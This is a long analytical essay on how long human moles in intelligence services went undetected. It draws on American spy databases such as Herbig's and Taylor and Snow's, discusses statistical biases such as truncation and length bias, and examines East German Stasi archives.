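# How Long Moles Go Undetected, and Why

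## What a mole is and how time to detection is measured

A mole is a member of an institution who secretly serves an outside power while keeping a trusted position. Most known cases come from intelligence services, armed forces and government ministries, where even a clerk may handle papers that a rival state would pay for. Some moles have lasted for decades, but many other people who tried the same thing lasted only a few weeks or failed with their first telephone call to an embassy. Measuring how long moles usually last requires a start point and an end point, and writers on espionage have chosen these differently.

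A mole works for a foreign intelligence service, called the sponsoring service. The handler is the officer of that service who instructs the mole, collects the material and pays for it. A defector leaves one side for the other, usually bringing knowledge of the first side's secrets. Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, use "mole" only for foreign agents who enter a country to penetrate its security organisations. Newspapers also use it for native-born traitors, and that wider sense is now the common one.

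Counterintelligence is the work of finding and stopping an adversary's spies, and the word also refers to the units that do it. *Counterintelligence, Homeland Security, and Domestic Intelligence* (Poteat, 2017) quotes the American legal definition from a 1981 presidential order. That definition also covers sabotage, assassination and terrorism, but excludes "personnel, physical, document or communications security programs". Checking an applicant's background and searching bags at the gate are therefore not formally counterintelligence.

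Six services come up again and again in the history of moles:

- The CIA collects foreign intelligence for the United States, partly by recruiting sources abroad.
- The FBI investigates espionage inside the United States and makes the arrests.
- MI5 is Britain's domestic security service and looks for foreign spies in Britain.
- MI6 is Britain's foreign intelligence service and runs sources abroad.
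- The KGB handled both foreign spying and internal security for the Soviet Union until 1991.
- The GRU is Soviet, now Russian, military intelligence and runs sources of its own.

A volunteer offers to spy unasked, while a recruit accepts an approach from a service, a friend or a relative. In *Treason 101*, a US government security-education text, Fischer counted 87 volunteers among 140 American spies, against 24 whom family or friends had recruited and 29 whom a foreign service had. Almost 40% of the volunteers failed at their first attempt, compared with 7% of the recruits, probably because a volunteer has to make the first contact, often with an embassy that the FBI watches. Taylor and Snow counted at least 16 Americans who had telephoned or walked into the Soviet embassy since 1976 to offer secrets. FBI agents met all of them, bought the material and arrested them. Fischer's figures cover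 only people whom the authorities caught, so they don't give a volunteer's true odds.

### Three clocks

Detection latency is the time from a spy's first betrayal to arrest or other exposure. Active duration is the time during which the spy was passing information, and it can end long before anyone finds out. Identification lag runs from the institution's first sign that it has a mole until investigators name the right person. Active duration is the measure to use for estimating damage. Detection latency is the better measure of how long betrayal can go unnoticed, while identification lag mostly reflects how well investigators did after the first sign of a mole.

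The case of Robert Lipka, described by Thompson (2026) in *Former Intelligence Analyst Arrested for Espionage (23 FEB 1996)*, shows how much the three can differ. Lipka was a US Army clerk at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes. In 1964, aged 19, he began working in the agency's central communications room, where he took classified reports off the teleprinters and distributed or destroyed them. In September 1965 he went to the Soviet embassy and offered to sell secrets. Over the next few years he earned about $27,000 from this, four times his annual salary. When he left the Army and the NSA in August 1967, he took a stock of documents with him, and he may have kept supplying the KGB from it into the early 1970s. He then broke off contact, claiming he had been an American double agent all along, which the KGB did not believe, and became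 a schoolteacher. The FBI arrested him on 23 February 1996.

Taylor and Snow, who listed 139 Americans charged with spying in the Cold War period, date Lipka's espionage from 1965 to 1974 and count it as nine years. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, lists 209 people with the date each one began spying and the date of arrest, and for Lipka those dates are thirty years apart. Both figures are defensible, since the first is an active duration and the second a latency. Neither list gives the time he spent at the NSA after he began to spy, which was only about two years. In the strict sense he was a mole only for those two years, because he no longer worked for the agency during the other 28.

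Lipka's identification lag is harder to measure. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Long Arm of the Law Nabs Suspected Spy*, American officials had long suspected a Soviet mole at the NSA, but it is unclear whether anything behind that suspicion pointed to Lipka. Another candidate was Jack Dunlap, another clerk, whom Lipka had replaced. Dunlap had also sold secrets to the KGB and had killed himself, according to an FBI affidavit reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Ex-GI Charged as Soviet Spy in Cold War Era*. A firmer starting point is 1992, when the KGB archivist Vasili Mitrokhin gave British intelligence the files he had been copying for twenty years. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the British passed the lead to the FBI, and an undercover agent telephoned Lipka in the spring of 1993. In Spyscape's *Episode 102*, the FBI's case agent, John Whiteside, describes confirming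 the name from a listing of Lipka's wife as a nurse and from county divorce records. Counted from 1992, the lag was about a year. Measured the same way, the lag for Aldrich Ames of the CIA was about six years.

Lipka is an extreme case but not a freak, and the published lists are less consistent than they look.

| Spy | Began | Stopped passing information | Arrest | Duration in Taylor and Snow | Start to arrest in Herbig |
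| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robert Lipka, NSA clerk | 1965 | by 1974 | 1996 | 9 years | 30 years |
| Joseph Helmich, Army warrant officer | 1963 | 1964 | 1981 | 2 years | 18 years |
| Roy Rhodes, Army sergeant | 1951 | 1953 | 1957 | 7 years | 5½ years |

After Soviet officers had compromised Rhodes with a woman, he sold them information about his earlier code training and about other embassy staff. According to NCISA (2019), an association of US naval investigators, he broke off contact when he went home in 1953, and a defector named him in 1957. He therefore spied for two years at most. Taylor and Snow count his espionage to 1958, after his arrest, but stop the count for Lipka and Helmich when the spying ended, so their column combines two different measures of duration.

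Across a whole database, the choice of measure matters less than these cases suggest. Of the 68 people in Herbig's list who began spying before 1980, her own coding of duration puts 25 (37%) at five years or more. Subtracting the start dates from the arrest dates in her appendix gives 29 (43%). For most spies, the arrest ended the spying, so both measures give the same duration. The choice affects an average more than a share, because measuring to arrest adds 21 years to the total for a single case like Lipka's.

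Even the date of arrest depends partly on policy. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) describes a secret 1954 agreement that let the CIA alone decide whether to refer an employee suspected of a crime to the Justice Department. President Ford ended the agreement in 1976. Herbig and Wiskoff also describe the case of William Weisband, who told Moscow about Venona, the American project that was decoding Soviet cables. The FBI identified him in 1953 through Venona itself. Prosecutors would not discuss the project in open court, so Weisband served a year for contempt and was never charged with espionage. A measure that counts only arrests for espionage would treat him as never detected.

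### How spies come to light

*Treason 101* lists four ways American investigators find spies: a source inside the foreign service, routine counterintelligence monitoring, a tip from a friend or spouse, and the spy's own mistakes.

The first route covers defectors such as Mitrokhin and moles working in the other direction. Monitoring means watching known foreign officers, embassies and telephone lines, and it works best on people making their first approach. Taylor and Snow found that 23% of the spies detected between 1945 and 1977 were caught on their first attempt, against 38% from 1978 onwards. They attribute much of the increase to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which created a secret court to authorise wiretaps and so made the evidence easier to use at trial. That is plausible, but the government also became more willing to prosecute in those years and, as Herbig and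 Wiskoff point out, there was a wave of young military volunteers who were unskilled at spying.

Tips tend to come from people who have been close to the spy. The FBI learned of John Walker, who ran a spy ring in the US Navy, when his former wife reported him. Taylor and Snow were amazed at how many mistakes spies made. Robert Haguewood, a sailor, told an off-duty policeman, a stranger on the next bar stool, that he wanted to sell secrets to the Soviets.

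The routes overlap, so any count of them is unreliable. Mitrokhin's files implicated Lipka, his former wife reported him in 1993, and in 1994 the retired KGB general Oleg Kalugin published a memoir describing an unnamed soldier at the NSA who was almost certainly Lipka. Lipka also talked freely to the undercover agent. A researcher choosing a single cause of detection could defend three of the four. Weisband fits none of them, since code-breakers found him.

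The best-known figure on the subject is that about half of the Americans who held a security clearance and were arrested for espionage were exposed by a source in, or a defector from, the intelligence service they spied for. Military.com's *Be Aware* still carries this claim almost word for word. The wording goes back to *Treason 101*, which gives no source for it. Fischer's companion page of statistics, the obvious place to look for one, draws on a Defense Security Service database of 148 public cases from 1945 to 1998. It tabulates age, motive, payment, foreign relatives and length of espionage, but not how anyone was caught.

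Fischer's page does show where two neighbouring figures came from. *Treason 101* reports that 26% of cleared Americans arrested in the past twenty years were stopped before they did any damage, and that 47% were caught in their first year. In Fischer's table, the same percentages describe all offenders since the Second World War, cleared or not, and the 47% includes the 26%. Since the training text misdescribes both of these figures, the one that can't be checked deserves some caution.

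Other researchers have collected the relevant facts but haven't published a count that would test the estimate. Wood and Wiskoff (1992), in *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II*, describe a Defense Intelligence Agency study of 54 cases that recorded how each spy was discovered, but the findings they report from it concern matters such as motives and schooling. Herbig gathered details of detection where she could and warns that open sources are often deliberately vague about them. So "about half" rests on the judgement of officials who wrote training material. They may have drawn on classified files, but they also had a reason to stress this route, because the text is meant to persuade readers that cleverness can't protect a spy.

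If the estimate is still roughly right, sources inside the foreign service exposed about two-thirds of the spies who managed to pass information, since about a quarter of Fischer's offenders failed at the first attempt and monitoring probably caught most of those. The figure is rough because the denominators don't quite match, but it suggests that these sources account for a far larger share of detections among longer-lasting spies than among beginners.

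A mole's survival therefore often depends on events outside his own institution. The NSA could have caught Lipka between 1965 and 1967, but by his own account its guards searched briefcases and packages, not people. His thirty years undetected ended because of an archivist in Moscow and the collapse of the state the archivist worked for. Sources told the Los Angeles Times that at least two dozen KGB officers changed sides over about fifteen years, many of them as the Soviet empire broke up. So the hazard, meaning the chance that a spy not yet found will be found in a given period, can stay low for decades and then jump for every mole in the same set of files. A long latency is weak evidence that the institution was careless or the mole skilful, because it may only mean that nobody with the right files had yet defected.

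### What the evidence samples

Databases such as Herbig's cover people who were caught and whose cases became public. Herbig and Wiskoff acknowledge that this leaves out spies whose cases remain classified, spies whom the authorities identified but chose not to prosecute, and spies whom nobody has identified. The archives of sponsoring services can include people who were never caught, but only if someone copied their files or a government later opened them. Official inquiries and declassified case files give much more detail, but on a small number of cases, most of which did enough damage to force an investigation. The records of mole hunts (internal searches for a suspected but unidentified mole) include suspects, some of them innocent. Surveys and experiments mostly use ordinary employees, hardly any of whom will ever spy, to learn whether they would notice or report a colleague who did.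 Computer logs cover everyone who uses a system, but only for recent decades and only for what the system records.

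## Databases of arrested spies and how long they lasted

The fullest public record of how long American spies lasted comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the Pentagon set up in 1986 after the arrest of John Walker's Navy ring. Its researchers have published four reports from one growing database, which covered 117 spies in 1992 (Wood and Wiskoff), 150 in 2002 (Herbig and Wiskoff), 173 in 2008 (Herbig, *Changes in Espionage by Americans*) and 209 in 2017 (Herbig). The 2017 report seems to be the latest, since Small Wars Journal was still republishing it in September 2025.

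### Who is in the lists

Courts convicted most of the 209 of spying or trying to spy. Herbig also includes people who died, defected or bargained for a lesser charge, if the evidence of spying was clear, and some people charged as unregistered agents of a foreign government. Over the years, several coders used a codebook to record the details, mainly from newspapers, biographies and published case histories. They looked in classified files for some of the missing facts.

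The database's scope has changed over time. Herbig and Wiskoff moved the spies of the Second World War to a separate file. Herbig's 2017 report covers classic espionage, which means passing national defence secrets to a foreign government, as well as leaks to the press, breaches of export controls and theft of trade secrets. Classic espionage makes up 94% of the cases that began before 1980 but 78% of those that began since 1990. Seven people in the newest group weren't moles, because they gave their information to other Americans, usually journalists.

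Taylor and Snow used a narrower legal test, including only Americans whom the government had officially charged with spying. But their list starts earlier and includes wartime cases, so it has the Rosenbergs, whom Herbig's does not. William Weisband, who betrayed the Venona project, is missing from both. Taylor and Snow left him out because he was never charged with espionage, and Herbig and Wiskoff left him out because he spied during the war and the years just after it.

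Despite these differences, both lists include many spies who were active only briefly, if at all, and many who lasted for years. Taylor and Snow's appendix lists 44 of 139 spies (32%) as having spied in a "single instance" and 43 (31%) as having spied for five years or more. In Herbig's coding, the authorities intercepted 54 of 209 (26%) before they could pass anything, and 56 (27%) spied for at least five years.

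The databases agree much less on individual dates. Taylor and Snow list Robert Kim, who worked for naval intelligence and passed secrets to South Korea, as a spy for 17 years, while Herbig lists him for five months. For Jonathan Pollard, who sold Navy secrets to Israel, Taylor and Snow give nine years and Herbig gives 17 months. Taylor and Snow are also inconsistent about Aldrich Ames, whose treason begins in 1991 in their text and in 1984 in their appendix; Herbig dates it to April 1985. Her dates deserve more trust, if only because she had another twenty years of published material to draw on.

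Europe has no series as old as PERSEREC's. *Espionage by Europeans* (Jonsson, 2024) is modelled on the American studies and uses court convictions from 2010 to 2021. Jonsson and Jakob Gustafsson had earlier found 62 people involved in publicly known cases of insider espionage, 42 of whom were convicted. In the Swedish Defence Research Agency's *Threat of spies is increasing in Europe* (2022), Jonsson called this the tip of an iceberg. Nearly two-thirds of the cases came from the Baltic states and Poland, according to PISM, a Polish foreign-policy institute. That may partly reflect how hard those governments look for spies. *Europe is split over how to thwart Putin's spies* (Fitzwilliam, 2024) describes the Baltic states and Finland as much bolder against Russian espionage than some of their neighbours.

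The same Swedish agency has since published *Spies Among Us*, which covers 70 spies convicted in 20 countries between 2008 and 2024, according to BB.LV's *Spies, just spies everywhere* (2026). Its researchers also interviewed prosecutors and journalists, and they suspect that many cases went unreported, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Espionage in Europe becomes more complex*. Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* notes that 47 of the 70 had links to Russia. Some spies in Europe do last a long time. Viacheslav Morozov, a professor at Estonia's leading university, had spied for Moscow for 14 years, Fitzwilliam writes. But the American list is the better source for the distribution of how long spies went undetected. A newer dataset, in *Russia's low-level agents*, covers 145 people who carried out covert actions in Europe between 2022 and 2025. They were low-paid hires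 rather than trusted members of an institution, so how long they lasted would be a poor guide to how long a mole lasts.

### Stings and the short cases

Herbig sorts the 209 by when they began to spy and by how long the spying went on.

| Length of spying | Began 1947–79 (68 people) | Began 1980–89 (74) | Began 1990–2015 (67) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intercepted before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
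| Under 1 year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| 1 to 4.9 years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| 5 years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

She calls the steady fall in the bottom row heartening. The fall may be an artefact, because long-lasting spies who began recently have had less time to be caught. None of the seven leakers lasted five years, but leaving them out would change the last figure in that row only slightly, to 20%.

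FBI stings account for much of the top row. Daniel Richardson, an Army tank instructor demoted for chronic lateness, telephoned the Soviet embassy in Washington to offer secrets. FBI agents intercepted the call and met him, posing as KGB officers, and he gave them a manual and some circuitry from an M-1 tank. Herbig dates the start of his spying to January 1988 and his arrest to the 14th of that month. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the aircraft maker Northrop, tried to sell radar technology for $25,000 to a man he thought was a KGB agent but who worked for the FBI. His case also began and ended within a month. The stings have continued, and at least ten of the people who began spying after 1990 did business in hotel or motel rooms, where the FBI likes to record its stings.

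In a sting, the FBI controls both the meeting and the arrest, so the time between them mostly reflects how long agents need to collect evidence. That time doesn't show whether the Army or Northrop would have noticed a man who had found a real buyer. The short cases are good evidence that approaching a Soviet embassy was dangerous, but much weaker evidence that American institutions quickly spotted spies among their own staff. Routine vetting has a poor record of catching them. Herbig and Wiskoff found at least six Americans who went through security screening while spying and kept their clearances.

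The share of spies caught at the first attempt rose from 23% to 38%, and Taylor and Snow credit much of that rise to the surveillance act of 1978. Before the act, courts often rejected evidence from wiretaps that no judge had approved, and the FBI became reluctant to use it. Attorneys General approved an average of 177 such surveillances a year between 1965 and 1974, while the secret court the act created approved about 530 a year between 1980 and 1994. Wood and Wiskoff had earlier looked at the same surge in failed attempts but said they could not determine its cause.

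Later figures suggest that the act was not the main reason the interception rate rose. According to Herbig and Wiskoff, the court received 1,012 applications in 2000, more than three times as many as in 1980. If surveillance were driving the interceptions, their share should have kept rising, but it fell from 39% to 28%. The rate rose in the 1980s because many more people tried and failed, not because fewer succeeded. Of the spies who began in that decade, 45 passed information, or 4.5 a year, compared with fewer than two a year over the previous 33 years.

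Lower-ranking military spies were also intercepted more often. In Wood and Wiskoff's data, the authorities intercepted 10 of the 13 spies from the three lowest enlisted ranks, 13 of the 30 from the next three, and none of the 11 senior sergeants, chief petty officers and warrant officers. Herbig and Wiskoff suggest calling the 1980s the "decade of the unsuccessful spy." The act probably made stings easier to run and to use in court, but an increase in clumsy beginners explains the jump better.

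### The full distribution

Herbig's top category, five years or more, groups a spy who lasted six years with one who lasted thirty. Her appendix gives a start date and an arrest date for everyone, which allows a finer division. The following distribution is based on the time between those dates, assuming the middle of the year where no month appears. Two people she could not class as volunteers or recruits are in the first column only.

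| Start to arrest | All (209) | Volunteers (120) | Recruits (87) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 year | 84 (40%) | 67 (56%) | 17 (20%) |
| 1 to 5 years | 59 (28%) | 30 (25%) | 28 (32%) |
| 5 to 10 years | 30 (14%) | 14 (12%) | 16 (18%) |
| 10 to 20 years | 18 (9%) | 6 (5%) | 11 (13%) |
| 20 years or more | 18 (9%) | 3 (3%) | 15 (17%) |
| Median | 2 years | 8 months | 4½ years |

The median for the whole list is two years, but a small number of very long cases raise the mean to about 5.3. The 18 people who lasted twenty years or more account for about 42% of all the time that the 209 spent undetected, while the 84 who lasted less than a year account for about 2%. Wood and Wiskoff report a similar typical duration from a 1988 Defense Intelligence Agency study, in which most of the 54 military-linked spies examined had lasted two years or less.

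The median of two years is a fair description of Americans who tried to spy and got caught. It understates how long working spies lasted, because 54 people, about a quarter of the list, were intercepted before they passed anything. If those were also the 54 shortest cases, which can't be far wrong, the median for the other 155 is about three and a half years.

These figures count time up to the date of arrest, so 66 people lasted at least five years, compared with 56 in Herbig's own table. The difference is largest for the 1980s, where the share lasting that long is 34% by this count and 26% in Herbig's table.

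Some of the dates are clearly wrong. Benjamin Bishop's spying is listed as starting in month 15, and Donald King's arrest is dated nine years before his first offence. Marta Velazquez, who spied for Cuba, is listed as arrested in 2002, though Herbig says elsewhere that she came to light only after 2008. Defectors such as William Martin and Bernon Mitchell of the NSA, who were never arrested, have arrest dates too. About a third of the start dates give only a year, as do 16 of the 18 for the longest cases. An error of six months hardly matters over twenty years, but a date with only a year has often been reconstructed long afterwards. These problems would not move the median much, but the count of very long cases is less reliable.

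### Why recruits lasted longer

Fifteen of the 18 longest-lasting spies were recruits. The three volunteers were Robert Hanssen of the FBI, Robert Lipka of the NSA and Norman Rees, an engineer who sold industrial secrets to the Soviets from 1942 to 1971.

Part of the difference comes from the risk volunteers take when they first approach a buyer. In Wood and Wiskoff's data, volunteers were 63% of all spies but 91% of those intercepted, and 40 of the 43 recruits passed information.

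Volunteers who got through the first year did better from then on than they had before, but still not as well as recruits. Of the 53 volunteers who lasted a year, 23 (43%) reached five years, compared with 42 of 70 recruits (60%). Nine of those 23 volunteers reached ten years, compared with 26 of the 42 recruits. Stings alone would not explain this remaining gap, so something other than the first approach must have protected at least some recruits.

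How long recruits lasted varied by sponsor. Of the 209 people on the list, 90 spied, or tried to spy, for the Soviet Union or Russia. Recruits in this group were still safer than volunteers early on: 9 of the 26 recruits (35%) lasted less than a year, compared with 41 of the 64 volunteers (64%). But 4 of the recruits (15%) and 7 of the volunteers (11%) lasted ten years or more, which is no real difference with numbers this small. By contrast, 13 of the 24 recruits who worked for Cuba or China lasted at least ten years. Most of the other recruits who lasted that long worked for East Germany, Hungary or Czechoslovakia.

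How people came to spy explains the short cases fairly well, but the country they spied for may matter more in the long ones. One possible reason is that many Soviet officers and files reached the West. Another is that the FBI spent most of the Cold War watching the Soviets. A third is motive. Michael Sulick, who wrote a history of American spies, thinks ideological spies are harder to detect and that Ana Montes lasted so long partly because she took no money from Cuba. Recruits were also more likely than volunteers to have ties to the country they served. Herbig and Wiskoff found that foreign services had recruited two-fifths of the spies with foreign relatives or connections, but only 6% of the others. These explanations overlap too much to be separated with data on only 87 recruits.

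Even 87 overstates the independent evidence. Family or friends brought in 30 of the recruits, and when investigators found one member of such a group, they often found the rest. Kendall Myers of the State Department and his wife, who both spied for Cuba, appear as two cases of 29 years each, though a single investigation ended both. The 18 longest cases have only 14 different arrest dates.

It is also easier to set the start date too early for a recruit than for a volunteer. A volunteer begins with an offer, which usually leaves a trace, but a recruit may have years of friendly contact with a foreign service before handing over anything secret. Herbig dates Montes's spying from 1980, about four years before Cuban intelligence recruited her. Correcting that date would move her out of the group who lasted twenty years or more.

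## Spies missing from the databases: statistical corrections and opened archives

Spies missing from the list are a bigger problem than the dating of Ana Montes's case, which only moves one entry from one row to another. Some were never caught, and others had not yet been caught when the researchers stopped counting. Both gaps tend to make spies' careers look shorter than they were. Even a complete list would leave a further distortion, because the spies at large on any one day are not a representative sample of everyone who has ever spied.

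### What arrests cannot reveal

Survivorship bias arises when a sample includes only cases that passed some filter, which in espionage is getting caught. Taylor and Snow say they left undetected traitors out of their data, and Herbig has no doubt that some cases remain undiscovered. Neither study estimates how many spies are missing, and arrest records alone can't provide an estimate.

The number of arrests is the number of spies multiplied by the share whom the authorities catch, and a list of arrests gives only the product. Herbig's appendix could look exactly as it does if 300 Americans had spied and the authorities had caught about two-thirds of them, or if 2,000 had spied and the authorities had caught one in ten. The latencies don't reveal the share caught either. Arrests become rare after thirty years, perhaps because hardly any spies are left to find by then, or because those who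 are left have retired and nobody is looking for them.

Half of the 209 spies on the list were caught within two years, but the list leaves out spies who were never caught. If there were one uncaught spy for every two on the list, the authorities would have needed about seven years to catch half of all spies. If the uncaught outnumbered the caught, the authorities would never catch half of them all.

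### Spies who had not been found by 2015

Someone who began spying in 2005 could appear in a list that closed in 2015 only if the authorities caught him within about ten years. Statisticians call this right truncation, meaning that a dataset omits cases not yet discovered when it closed. The problem is worse than the usual gap in a medical follow-up study, where researchers know which patients are still alive, because nobody knows who the undiscovered spies are or how many there are.

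The history of the American database shows the effect. Herbig added 36 people between her 2008 and 2017 reports, and some of them had begun spying decades earlier. Ben-Ami Kadish, who passed secrets to Israel, began in 1979, and the FBI arrested him in April 2008. Kendall Myers and his wife began in 1980 and were not caught until June 2009. A study at the start of 2008 of spies who began around 1980 would have missed these three, who each lasted about 29 years.

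We can estimate how much of the improvement since the Cold War could come from truncation by assuming that the spies of 1990 to 2015 took as long to catch as the 68 people on Herbig's list who began before 1980, and that new spies began at an even rate through those 26 years. A spy's chance of appearing by the end of 2015 would then be (26 − L)/26, where L is the latency in years, and zero if L is more than 26. That chance is 25 in 26 for a spy who takes one year to catch, one in two for a spy who takes 13 years, and zero for a spy who lasts thirty years, as Robert Lipka did.

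Weighting each of the 68 by that chance gives the list that researchers would have seen in 2015 if nothing had changed. Twenty-nine of the original 68 (43%) took five years or more to arrest. That share falls to between 23% and 24% in the weighted list, and is 18% (12 of 67) in Herbig's real list. Truncation alone would therefore produce about 20 points of the 25-point drop. The remaining shortfall is about four people, which could easily be chance.

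The same calculation for shorter periods gives a check.

| Began spying | People on the list | Took 5 years or more to arrest | Expected if latencies had stayed as before 1980 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1947–79 | 68 | 43% | (benchmark) |
| 1980–89 | 74 | 34% | 40% |
| 1990–99 | 28 | 29% | 33% |
| 2000–15 | 39 | 10% | 16% |
| 1990–2015 together | 67 | 18% | 23–24% |

Spies who began in the 1990s lasted about as long as those who began in the 1980s. The steep drop comes after 2000, among spies whose careers could be followed for at most 16 years. Truncation explains less of the dip in the 1980s, when many new spies were clumsy, because everyone who began then could be followed for at least 26 years.

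These figures are approximate, partly because new spies did not begin at an even rate. The latest arrest in Herbig's appendix dates from November 2013, and closing the window at the end of that year lowers the expected share to 22%. The benchmark is also unusual because the collapse of the Soviet bloc exposed several long-hidden spies within a few years, and later spies have faced nothing similar. Even the oldest group is incomplete, since the FBI did not arrest Manuel Rocha, who had worked for Cuba since the 1970s, until 2023.

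One change remains after the correction. Truncation alone would raise the share of spies intercepted before they passed anything from 9% to about 12%, but the actual share for 1990 to 2015 is 28%. Among spies who passed something, about 27% would be expected to last five years or more, and about 25% of those on the list did, assuming that all twelve long-lasting spies passed something. American authorities got better at stopping beginners, or faced clumsier ones, but the list gives no good evidence that they got quicker at finding spies who had already begun passing material.

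### Cases that surfaced later

The calculation also implies that, if latencies had not changed, the 67 people on the list would be only about 71% of those who began between 1990 and 2015 and whom the authorities would eventually catch. About 27 more would not yet have surfaced, and some 24 of those would have lasted at least five years. About 16 of the 27 should have surfaced by the end of 2026.

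Some have. US prosecutors gave the following dates for three of them.

| Spy | Sponsor | Began | Arrest | Time to arrest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peter Debbins, Army Special Forces officer | Russia | December 1996 | August 2020 | almost 24 years |
| Alexander Yuk Ching Ma, former CIA officer | China | March 2001 | August 2020 | 19 years |
| Jerry Chun Shing Lee, former CIA officer | China | April 2010 | January 2018 | almost 8 years |

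Adding them to Herbig's group raises the share who took at least five years from 12 of 67 to 15 of 70, or 21%. They have a larger effect on the maximum. The longest case in the group had been that of Katrina Leung, an FBI informant whom Herbig lists for 13 years. Debbins and Ma both lasted well beyond that, and neither case was publicly known in 2015.

Lee, Ma and Debbins each fit the usual idea of a mole imperfectly. Lee left the CIA in 2007, three years before Chinese officers offered him money. Ma left it in 1989, but the FBI's Honolulu office hired him as a contract linguist in 2004, after he had begun to spy. Debbins first dealt with Russian intelligence before he became an Army officer. According to prosecutors, he stopped spying in 2011, so he was inactive for his last nine years undetected.

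Three cases can't confirm a prediction of sixteen, and these three are prominent partly because they lasted so long. A proper test needs an updated list that includes the short and obscure cases. But anyone who began spying by the end of 2015 and whom the FBI arrests in 2021 or later has lasted at least five years, so new arrests can now only raise this group's share.

### Who is undetected on a given day

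Even if Herbig's list were complete, it would be a misleading guide to the moles inside an institution at any particular moment, because long-lasting cases are over-represented among those active at one time. This effect is called length bias. A spy who lasts twenty years is present on more than 7,000 days, compared with 14 for a spy who lasts two weeks.

The 36 people on the list who lasted ten years or more are 17% of the total, but they account for about 64% of all the years that the 209 spent undetected. On 1 January 1985, 37 of the 209 had begun to spy and had not yet been arrested, including John Walker and Robert Hanssen. Of these, 23 (62%) lasted ten years or more in all, compared with 17% of the whole list. Their average time from start to arrest was about 16 years, three times the average for the whole list.

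The list suggests that a new spy who is eventually caught has about a one in six chance of lasting ten years, while for a spy already in place and undetected the chance is about six in ten. A security officer therefore can't conclude, just because most arrested spies lasted under five years, that any mole in the building probably arrived recently.

The snapshot counts some people who had stopped spying, such as Lipka, so it shows who remained to be found better than who was still doing damage. It also omits anyone who was spying in 1985 and has never been caught. Including them would probably make the long-lasting share even larger.

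### East German agents in West Germany

East Germany offers the best chance to test arrest data against the records of the service that ran the spies, because much of what its secret police knew became available after the state collapsed. The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, policed the population at home and spied abroad, mainly through a branch called the HV A.

According to Herbstritt's *Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter von Stasi und Securitate in der Bundesrepublik* (2017), about 3,000 West Germans and West Berliners were secretly working for the Stasi at the end of the 1980s, and about 12,000 did so over the forty years of German division. Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's online collection, lists only 1,550 agents in West Germany in 1989, but that figure covers only those run by the HV A, and other Stasi departments had agents there too.

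Many of the people in both totals were not moles. Herbstritt's 12,000 include classic spies, businessmen who smuggled technology, informers who watched particular addresses, and petty criminals. About a quarter were women. The youngest was 16 and the oldest about 80. Some worked for the Stasi only briefly and others for more than forty years.

The two totals allow a rough estimate of the average length of service. If the network had had 3,000 members throughout the forty years, they would have served a total of 120,000 years, or ten years each. If it had grown steadily from nothing to 3,000, the total would have been 60,000 years, or five years each. The true average is probably between five and ten years, unless the network was once much larger than it was at the end. The American average of 5.3 years is near the bottom of that range, but the two are not directly comparable, because the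 German figure measures how long agents were active and includes agents who were never caught.

It is much harder to say how many of the 12,000 West Germany had caught before 1989. The 3,000 still working at the end had escaped so far, apart from any whom West German counterintelligence had secretly identified or turned. The other 9,000 had already stopped, so West Germany could have caught at most three-quarters of the total. The real share was probably far lower, because agents stopped for many other reasons, such as losing their access, falling out with their handlers, growing old or giving up.

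Klaus Rösler, an HV A colonel, wrote a dissertation in 1972 on the psychology of agents in the West. According to Herbstritt, Rösler found that most new recruits soon doubted their decision, and that officers often had to repeat part or all of the recruitment. Political conviction usually weakened with time, and many agents suffered from the secrecy and the fear of exposure. Officers pressed agents to take money and sign for it, partly because a signed receipt made it harder to leave. Eventually 80–90% of the agents took payment beyond their expenses, though only about 15% of those whom prosecutors later charged had joined for money alone.

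Not all spies who were never caught were highly skilled. Some tried spying, disliked it and stopped, and including them would lower the average duration. Others stayed for decades, partly because their handlers had made leaving risky. An arrest database misses both groups, so it isn't clear how far adding them would change the typical length of a spy's career. Adding them would, however, lower the estimate of how likely a spy was to be caught.

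A list of convictions would omit spies who are never caught and those who escape after being detected, as two agents of the Securitate, Romania's secret police, show. The Securitate recruited Fritz Cloos in a Romanian prison in 1955 and settled him in West Germany in 1961. He spent the next quarter of a century spreading a favourable picture of Romania there, and in 1976 he joined an advisory council of the Social Democratic Party on refugees and expellees. His service ended in 1987 because of his age, 78. He died undetected in 2004, and the journalist William Totok revealed his history from the files ten years later. The other agent, code-named "Gerda", helped the Securitate lure and capture three Romanian exiles between 1956 and 1958. American counterintelligence detected her within about two years, and the Securitate moved her and her family to East Germany.

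### What the German files miss and what they inflate

The HV A destroyed almost its whole archive in the first half of 1990, so researchers have had to reconstruct its operations from records it overlooked or had already lost. The best-known remnant, Rosenholz, is a set of microfilmed card indexes that the CIA obtained and later copied for the German government. One index links a person's real name to a registration number, and another links that number to a code name and a case. SIRA, an HV A database that archivists later decoded, catalogues the reports from each source. Together, Rosenholz and SIRA can show who an agent was, when the HV A opened the case and how long the reports kept coming.

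Rosenholz has nothing on anyone recruited after filming stopped in January 1988, and its cards for surnames beginning with La, Le and Li are missing, as the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs explained in a lecture summarised in Gedenkbibliothek's *Deutschland einig Spitzelland* (2011). Counting the names in Rosenholz would therefore miss some agents, and it would also include some people who had nothing to do with spying. Stasi couriers travelled on forged West German passports that carried the details of real people, which border guards had copied when those people visited East Germany. The visitors then had cards in the index.

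The files also cover some parts of the network better than others. *Die HV A und ihre Militärspionage* (Müller-Enbergs, 2021) describes the HV A as so divided that it could have two agents in the same West German office, run by different sections whose heads did not know of the overlap. The surviving evidence depends heavily on which departments kept copies and which retired officers chose to talk. Müller-Enbergs warns against judging the whole service by its star agents, such as the NATO source "Topas". He also points out that East Germany's defence ministry had its own intelligence service, which historians have often underrated and which reported mainly to Soviet military intelligence. The Stasi totals do not include that service's agents.

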